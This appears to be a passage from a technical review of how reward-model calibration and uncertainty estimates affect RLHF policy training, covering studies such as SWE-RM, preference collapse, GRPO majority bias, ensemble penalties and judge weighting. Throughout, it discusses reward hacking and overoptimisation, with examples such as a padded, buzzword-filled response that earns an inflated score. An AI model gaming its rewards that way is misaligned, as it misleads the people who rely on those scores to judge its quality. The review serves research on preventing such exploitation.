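| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Raw score, rescaled by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Raw score, rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The raw reward produced gibberish, such as "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens" in response to a request for slides on microchips in aerospace. But rescaling by the minimum and maximum did almost as well as the sigmoid without using win probabilities. At any moment, this method only divides the scores by a number, which is equivalent to using a larger β. The penalty in these runs was very weak, at β = 0.005, and in a separate test, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with raw scores. Much of the sigmoid's advantage over raw scores in the table may therefore come from the change in scale.

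Other results suggest that numerical stability also mattered. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make this prediction harder. The sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores, while the sigmoid run ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, raw scores finished slightly ahead, at about 84% versus 81%.

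Fu and colleagues also compared the win probabilities during training with an AI judge's verdicts. The probabilities tracked the verdicts up to about 80%, but the relationship weakened beyond that. Above 80%, a policy trained on raw scores still has a strong incentive to raise its score, whereas a sigmoid reward can increase by at most another 0.2. In a separate test of 200 comparisons, two of the researchers preferred the trained policy about as often as a second AI judge did (70% and 71.5%, against 68.5%), but each agreed with that judge on only about 75% of individual comparisons.

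### Scores read as chances of success

Some reward models predict success directly instead of comparing responses. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained models to read a coding agent's whole attempt at fixing a software issue and estimate the probability that it had succeeded. Two early versions improved best-of-n selection by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when they were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the first led to steady improvement and the second led to collapse. The first had about a third of the second's ECE, but it was also better at ranking successful attempts above failed ones: its AUROC was 0.095 higher.

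The researchers offer a mathematical reason why calibration should matter. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the expected update is the average of

s(τ) × ∇log π(τ)

where s(τ) is the score of attempt τ and ∇log π(τ) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes τ more likely. The ideal update would replace the score with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The bias is therefore the average of

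(s(τ) − probability that τ succeeded) × ∇log π(τ)

Shum and colleagues replace each attempt's probability with the success rate among all attempts with the same score. They conclude that a calibrated score produces no bias, but this doesn't follow. A model that gives every attempt 50% is calibrated if half of them succeed, yet the expected update is zero because every attempt gets the same reward. To guarantee an unbiased update, the score must be right for each attempt, not just on average.

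A large ECE can also be harmless. Adding 0.2 to every score raises the ECE of a calibrated model to 0.2 but leaves the expected update unchanged. Errors do harm when they vary with what the policy does, such as when the model overrates long attempts.

In their main experiment, the researchers added the final model's score to a reward based on software tests. An attempt that passed earned 1 plus its score, one that failed earned only its score, and an unfinished one earned its score minus 0.5. The scale of the score matters because a failed attempt scored at 0.95 earns almost as much as a passing one scored at 0.05. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the trained agents solved on four other benchmarks.

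| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and score | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Score only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Score from a poorly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the main benchmark, the combined reward reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone.

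The result in the last row may not be due to calibration alone, because the poorly calibrated model was also worse in other ways. It ranked attempts less accurately and had learned from 5,000 examples, all from one source, instead of about 100,000. Applying different temperatures to a single model and training an agent with each version would isolate the effect of scale.

### Why a perfect reward need not reproduce human preferences

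Even if every margin is correct, the trained policy may not choose responses as often as people do. Xiao and colleagues show this with the odds formula. At β = 1, a calibrated margin multiplies the reference policy's odds by the human odds, so the trained policy matches human preferences only if the reference policy was equally likely to choose either response. The table shows how often a fully trained policy would choose A over B if 70% of people prefer A.

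| Reference policy's share for A | Trained policy's share, β = 1 | Trained policy's share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.998% |

With no penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the policy to choose A every time. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a policy virtually ignores a minority's preferences.

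They looked for the conditions that cause it in Llama-2-7B and a smaller language model, OPT-1.3B. For pairs of sampled responses, the reference model's relative probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were more spread out. Differences in length may explain much of this, since each extra token lowers a response's probability. The comparison also exaggerates how strongly the reference model favors one recommendation over another. A model can recommend coffee in thousands of wordings, so the probability of one sentence is a poor measure of how often it recommends coffee rather than tea.

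Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for varied output, −log π(y). The best policy then chooses each response with probability proportional to e^(r(y)), which reproduces the Bradley–Terry odds for every pair. Applying this directly to OPT-1.3B produced nonsense, and perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text poorly, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. The final version therefore keeps the penalty for text that is improbable under the reference model.

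With β = 1, this version reduced the average KL divergence between Llama-2-7B's pairwise choices and the reward model's win probabilities from 2.23 to 1.57. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Because the policy was trained to match the reward model's predictions, it would also reproduce any miscalibration in them.

It is also not always desirable for a policy to give each answer as often as annotators prefer it. If 10% of annotators prefer an answer with a factual error, few users would want to receive it 10% of the time. The case for matching annotators' preferences is stronger on questions of opinion, but even there the training algorithm can prevent matching when the reward is designed to produce it.

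In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on survey questions with known distributions of human answers. The reward for an answer was twice the share of people who gave it, minus the share of the other sampled responses that gave it. A policy that maximises the average reward reproduces the human distribution.

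GRPO with two samples per question instead taught the policy to give the majority answer, even without dividing by the standard deviation. The two responses either match or don't, so they always receive the same deduction, and subtracting the group mean cancels it, leaving only the human share. The policy's squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. When the researchers instead credited each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, the error fell to 0.08.

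Larger groups reduce the problem but don't solve it. If people split 70 to 30 between two answers, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that a policy trained with GRPO ends up giving the majority answer 100% of the time with groups of four samples, 97% with groups of eight, and still 90% with unlimited samples.

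## Does acting on predicted uncertainty improve optimisation?

Several studies report better policies or better response selection after reducing or discarding rewards that the reward model is unsure of. None of them shows how much of the benefit depends on calibrated uncertainty estimates.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Policy training favours responses that the reward model overrates, so its scores can keep rising after quality has stalled or begun to fall. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Hahami and colleagues credit the standard demonstration to Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who in 2023 used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. As PPO training continued, the gold model's scores diverged from those of the reward model used for training.

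A common remedy is to lower the reward of responses whose scores are uncertain:

effective reward = μ − λσ²

Here μ is the average score from several reward models, σ is the standard deviation of their scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example below, B has the higher average score but is riskier.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2 | 3 |
| Proper standard deviation | 0.5 | 2 |
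| Effective reward, λ = 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| Effective reward if both standard deviations are estimated at half their proper size | 1.97 | 2.50 |

With the penalty, A scores higher than B. If the estimated standard deviations are half their correct size, the penalty falls to a quarter of its correct size and B scores higher again. A developer could correct this by quadrupling λ, but only if the estimates are too small by the same factor for every response.

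### Where the size of the penalty comes from

In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues popularised three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the average, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and the average minus a multiple of the variance. According to Hahami and colleagues, the last two rules, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached similar conclusions for best-of-n selection and PPO, but noted that an ensemble's members can share failures. They also found that the worst-case rule can do worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

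Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. Let p be the reward model's distribution over the possible rewards of a response. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, but pays β × KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

lowest value of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)] = −β log(average of e^(−r/β) under p)

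If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β). A very large β penalises any change to p so heavily that the result is the plain average. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule.

The researchers use the same β for the adversary as for the policy's KL penalty, so λ becomes 1/(2β) and needs no tuning. They present this as a simplification, since the two values could differ. Sharing β also keeps the uncertainty penalty in proportion to the scores. If every score doubles and the developer doubles β to compensate, the uncertainty penalty also doubles, whereas with a fixed λ it would quadruple.

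Whether the derivation supports pessimism depends on its starting point. Hahami and colleagues start by treating the best policy as a Bayesian inference and obtain μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the reward. The reason to subtract the uncertainty term instead is that policies exploit overestimates.

The simple formula can also fail badly when β is small. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 4 and the other two score it −1. The mean score is 3 and the variance is 4.

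| β | Effective reward, full formula | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −5.00 |

In the last row, the simple formula gives a reward far below the lowest of the ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the simple formula as a default, because a small ensemble gives poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance.

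Even the variance is hard to estimate. With five models, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 71%. In the first example, suppose B's scores come from a normal distribution with the proper standard deviation of 2, and the ensemble gets everything right except B's variance. The variance estimate would then be low enough, by chance alone, to put B ahead about 31% of the time with five models and about 7% of the time with 20.

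Another pitfall of ensembles is that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves the zero point of each model's scores arbitrary. Two models could give the same margin for every pair of responses while one scores everything 100 points higher. The scores would then look very uncertain, and the worst-case rule would always use the lower-scoring model's scores. To avoid this, *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training loss that pulls each model's scores towards zero, and says that others often overlook this step.

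### Two kinds of calibration

A penalty of σ²/(2β) is only useful if σ reflects how wrong the reward model is likely to be. Hahami and colleagues say their method requires this calibration, and they recommend training with soft labels and the Brier score to improve it. But those steps mainly improve win probabilities. A reward model's win probabilities could closely match agreement rates on familiar pairs even if the model has a small σ on unusual responses that it badly overrates.

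*RewardUQ* tests the uncertainty estimates more directly. It turns the plausible ranges for two responses' scores into a lower and an upper bound on the win probability, sorts the bounds into bins, and counts an error when the observed rate falls outside them. The average error was below 0.01 for the models the researchers examined most closely, but they had already excluded settings with an error above 0.01 on validation data. Very wide bounds pass automatically, so the test can detect a σ that is too small but not one that is too large. The test pairs also came from RewardBench, not from a policy trained to exploit the reward model.

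### Penalising ignorance or disagreement

A penalty based on an ensemble's spread targets uncertainty that more data could reduce. If every model has learned that a joke divides people evenly, their scores agree and the penalty is small. A penalty based on a Gaussian reward model's σ would be large for the same joke, because σ measures disagreement among annotators. More data would not remove that disagreement, so the policy would learn to avoid jokes, opinions and advice that people react to differently.

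Avoiding contested answers can hurt the people who would gain most from them. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' Pell Grant example, including information about the grants raises average reward by 1.2 units, but the variance across users is 19.4. Subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance gives an effective reward of −8.5, so a policy would leave the information out. An ensemble whose members had all learned the correct average would apply no penalty, because its members would agree.

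Caution is easier to defend when a response pleases most people slightly and seriously harms a few, for example when 80 users gain one unit each and 20 lose ten. The variance in this case is 19.4, but it would be the same if the 80 users each lost one unit and the 20 gained ten. A variance penalty therefore treats a large benefit to a minority the same as an equally large harm.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a method that reduces a reward when an ensemble disagrees about it or when annotators' estimates vary widely. The method cut reward hacking incidents by 93.6% in simple grid worlds, and the researchers also tested it on simulated robots. These tasks provide little evidence about the downsides of avoiding contested answers in conversation.

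### Best-of-n and PPO with the same reward models

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares policies as well as reward models. The researchers used each of the 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and the reward model chose the best of the first n. In PPO, the same Llama model trained against the reward model on 20,000 examples and then answered the 500 prompts. UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model, supplied the gold scores.

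The ordinary soft-label model, the majority-label model and the Gaussian model performed about equally well in best-of-n selection. During PPO, gold scores fell quickly for the majority-label and Gaussian models. The two-anchor models, which also learned from automatic quality ratings, did best in best-of-n selection and remained stable during PPO.

Poor calibration of win probabilities doesn't explain this pattern well. On human votes, the Gaussian model's Brier score was nearly as good as the soft-label model's, while the majority-label model's was much worse.

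The scale of the rewards is a more likely explanation. Majority labels produce larger margins, and training a Gaussian model on votes does not fix the scale of its means. The paper lists a single KL coefficient, 0.02, for PPO. If the researchers used the means as rewards, that coefficient may have restrained PPO less with the two models that failed. Scale has no effect on best-of-n selection, where the three models did equally well. Repeating the PPO runs with several KL coefficients would test this explanation.

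The researchers also tried selecting responses by a low quantile of the predicted reward distribution instead of its mean. The 10% quantile of a normal distribution is μ − 1.28σ. For responses A and B in the first example, this gives 1.36 and 0.44, so A is selected. If the predicted standard deviations are half what they should be, the quantiles are 1.68 and 1.72, and B is selected. Unlike ranking by a variance penalty with a fixed λ, ranking by a quantile gives the same order if all the means and standard deviations double.

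Selecting responses by lower quantiles of the two-anchor model's predictions led to higher gold scores. This is some of the most direct evidence that using a predicted spread can improve selection. But σ in this model reflects both annotator disagreement and the difficulty of predicting an automatic rating, so it is unclear which of the two was worth penalising. The gold model was trained on AI-generated labels and gives each response a single score, so it cannot show whether low quantiles reject answers that a minority of people would value highly.

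### Conformal intervals in GRPO

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use uncertainty to decide how strongly each response should influence GRPO. Their reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating a response would receive. They hold out 20% of the training data and choose how many quantile steps an interval must span to contain at least 90% of the held-out ratings. This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees that the intervals will, on average, contain at least 90% of the ratings for new responses from the same distribution.

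The paper illustrates the problem with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good, concise response scores 8. A long response full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20 and raises the group mean to 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the concise response an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66.

Pan and colleagues convert the width of each interval into a noise variance Nᵢ. They subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to get S, an estimate of the real variation in quality. The new advantage is

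S / (S + Nᵢ) × (reward − group mean) / √S

If the padded response's score has a noise standard deviation of 10 and the other responses' scores have 1, its advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. If the intervals are half as wide as they should be, the advantage falls only to 1.08, so the method depends heavily on calibrated intervals.

Under the formula, the concise response's advantage falls from −0.15 to −0.22. It stays negative because the group mean, which still includes the score of 20, is above the concise response's score. The method should help more with near-ties, where ordinary GRPO magnifies trivial differences. If the noise is larger than the spread of a group's rewards, S is close to zero and so are all the advantages.

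The noise estimate can also be wrong even when the intervals are right. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is about 3.29 standard deviations wide, but the printed formula divides the width by 1.645, which makes the noise standard deviation twice as large as it should be. The intervals also cover variation in the ratings, so a wide interval can reflect inconsistent raters as well as model uncertainty. The coverage guarantee applies to responses like the held-out ones, but a policy's responses become increasingly different from these during training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals unreliable.

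The experiments measure how well the model predicts ratings for the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The model explained 54% of the variance in ratings on HelpSteer (against 53% for the best alternative), 79% on UltraFeedback (77%) and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF (95.5%). None of the reported experiments trains a policy, although the abstract says that the method reduces reward hacking.

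### Weighting and dropping disputed ratings

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, using ratings from pairs of language models. The pairs rated medical and scientific answers from 1 to 5 against a written list of criteria.

Their first method weights each judge by 1/(1 + variance), where the variance comes from the probabilities the judge assigns to the five ratings. If one judge is certain of a 4 and another is split evenly between 1 and 5, the weights are 1 and 0.2. The combined rating is 3.83, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

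The second method drops a response from the update if the judges' ratings of it differ by more than a threshold, which was 1.2 points for the medical answers. To drop it, the method replaces its reward with the mean reward of the other responses in the group, so its advantage is zero. In Pan and colleagues' example, dropping the padded response would lower the group mean from 9 to 5.3 and give the concise response a positive advantage.

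The table shows scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The untrained model scored 0.257.

| Judges | Method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the best single judge | Rating alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, with dropping | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Average, with dropping | 0.295 |
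| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting, with dropping | 0.364 |

Confidence weighting alone did not beat the best single judge, but the combination did. The ranking held when a judge from a different model family regraded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

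The medical result is tentative because it depends heavily on the dropping threshold and the confidence formula. Of four thresholds tested with Gemini and DeepSeek, only one scored higher (0.330) than no dropping (0.314), and the others scored between 0.251 and 0.301. The researchers chose that threshold using 1,000 HealthBench prompts and also used HealthBench for the final evaluation. Replacing the confidence formula with the probability of the judge's most likely rating lowered the score from 0.336 to 0.214, even though the two judges' ratings were already close after dropping. Such large effects from small changes in reward suggest that results may vary a lot between training runs, and the HealthBench confidence intervals do not measure that variation.

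Dropping a disputed response is also milder than penalising it, because the response is not discouraged and its probability depends largely on the other updates. Liu and colleagues warn that dropping can discard cases in which one judge notices a safety problem that the other misses.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Uncertainty estimates can also help researchers choose which pairs to ask people to label, with the aim of finding those from which the reward model would learn most. Christiano and colleagues had mixed results with this idea in 2017. Gleave and Irving explored it for language reward models in 2022, using an ensemble trained on different random samples of the data.

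Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, measure this with information gain:

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of each model's prediction

Entropy is highest, at one bit, for a prediction of 50%. The table applies the formula to three pairs with the same average prediction.

| Predictions from the ensemble | Average prediction | Information gain |
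|---|---|---|
| All models predict 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Half predict 70%, half 30% | 50% | 0.12 bits |
| Half predict 95%, half 5% | 50% | 0.71 bits |

In the first row, the models all predict that people will be divided over the pair, so another vote would add little information. In the other two rows, the models' predictions differ, and a vote would help show which are right. Choosing pairs by a win probability near 50% would treat all three alike. The formula also depends on calibrated predictions. If the models in the last row are overconfident and should predict 70% and 30%, the formula makes the pair look six times as informative as it is.

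Zhou and Biyik's method needs only one network. It tracks uncertainty along a small set of directions in which the network's parameters can vary, and updates this uncertainty after each label. On simulated control tasks, it matched or beat four other approaches in calibration and in how much it learned from each label. Policies trained on its rewards were competitive with those from the other approaches, but not clearly better.

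### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a model that compares two responses directly. When that model's uncertainty is above a threshold, a stronger and more expensive language model judges the pair instead. This approach requires the comparison model to be less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty, and it was on both RewardBench and RM-Bench.

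Suppose a reward model is right on 55% of its 100 most uncertain pairs and 85% of the other 900, which makes it 82% accurate overall. If a stronger judge is right 90% of the time on any pair, sending it the 100 uncertain pairs raises overall accuracy to 85.5%. Sending it 100 random pairs would raise accuracy only to 82.8%.

A developer who can send only a fixed number of pairs to a stronger judge can choose the most uncertain ones, so the uncertainty estimates only need to rank the pairs correctly. Calibration becomes important if the developer instead consults the judge whenever the predicted chance of an error exceeds a threshold such as 20%. Neither rule helps much when a pair is uncertain because people disagree about it. The judge will still name one winner, whereas votes from several people would show the disagreement.

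### Separating calibration from accuracy

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) comes closest to isolating calibration, in a study of mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong. It compares two ways of getting a probability of correctness from the same 27-billion-parameter language model. One uses an output layer that Agnihotri and Kapoor's company, FuturixAI, had trained for making decisions, and the other uses the model's ordinary next-word probabilities. Both methods used the same prompt and calibration procedure, and each served as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B with a version of GRPO that preserves the reward's scale.

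The decision layer had an expected calibration error of 0.074 on 25,600 answers written during training, compared with 0.141 for next-word probabilities. Training with the decision layer raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key raised it to 76.9%, and random rewards added 0.65 points. But the decision layer also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than next-word probabilities did at every level of difficulty, so the study does not isolate the effect of calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor say the evidence only partly supports their hypothesis that the decision layer would also produce a better policy than next-word probabilities.

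On problems that the starting model mostly failed, the decision layer gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The resulting policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key, but the difference was not significant. Overconfidence did not necessarily cause this gap, because overestimating every answer's chance by the same amount would leave the advantages unchanged.

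Matching two reward models on benchmark accuracy would not isolate the effect of calibration. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted which reward model would train the better policy much less reliably than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set. Across reward models, RewardBench 2 accuracy was negatively correlated with policy improvement.

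The broadest studies of reward model calibration do not include policy training. *RewardUQ* omits it to assess the quality of uncertainty estimates separately from the many other factors that affect reinforcement learning. Thies and colleagues leave downstream effects to future work.

A cleaner experiment would use a single ensemble and change only the penalties. One policy would train on the ensemble's average scores, a second on the averages minus the uncertainty penalties, and a third on the averages minus the same penalties shuffled among the responses to each prompt. If the second policy did best at equal divergence from the starting model, the benefit would have to come from identifying which scores were unreliable. Rescaling the penalties for only some kinds of prompt, such as requests for advice, would then show how much uneven miscalibration harms optimisation.
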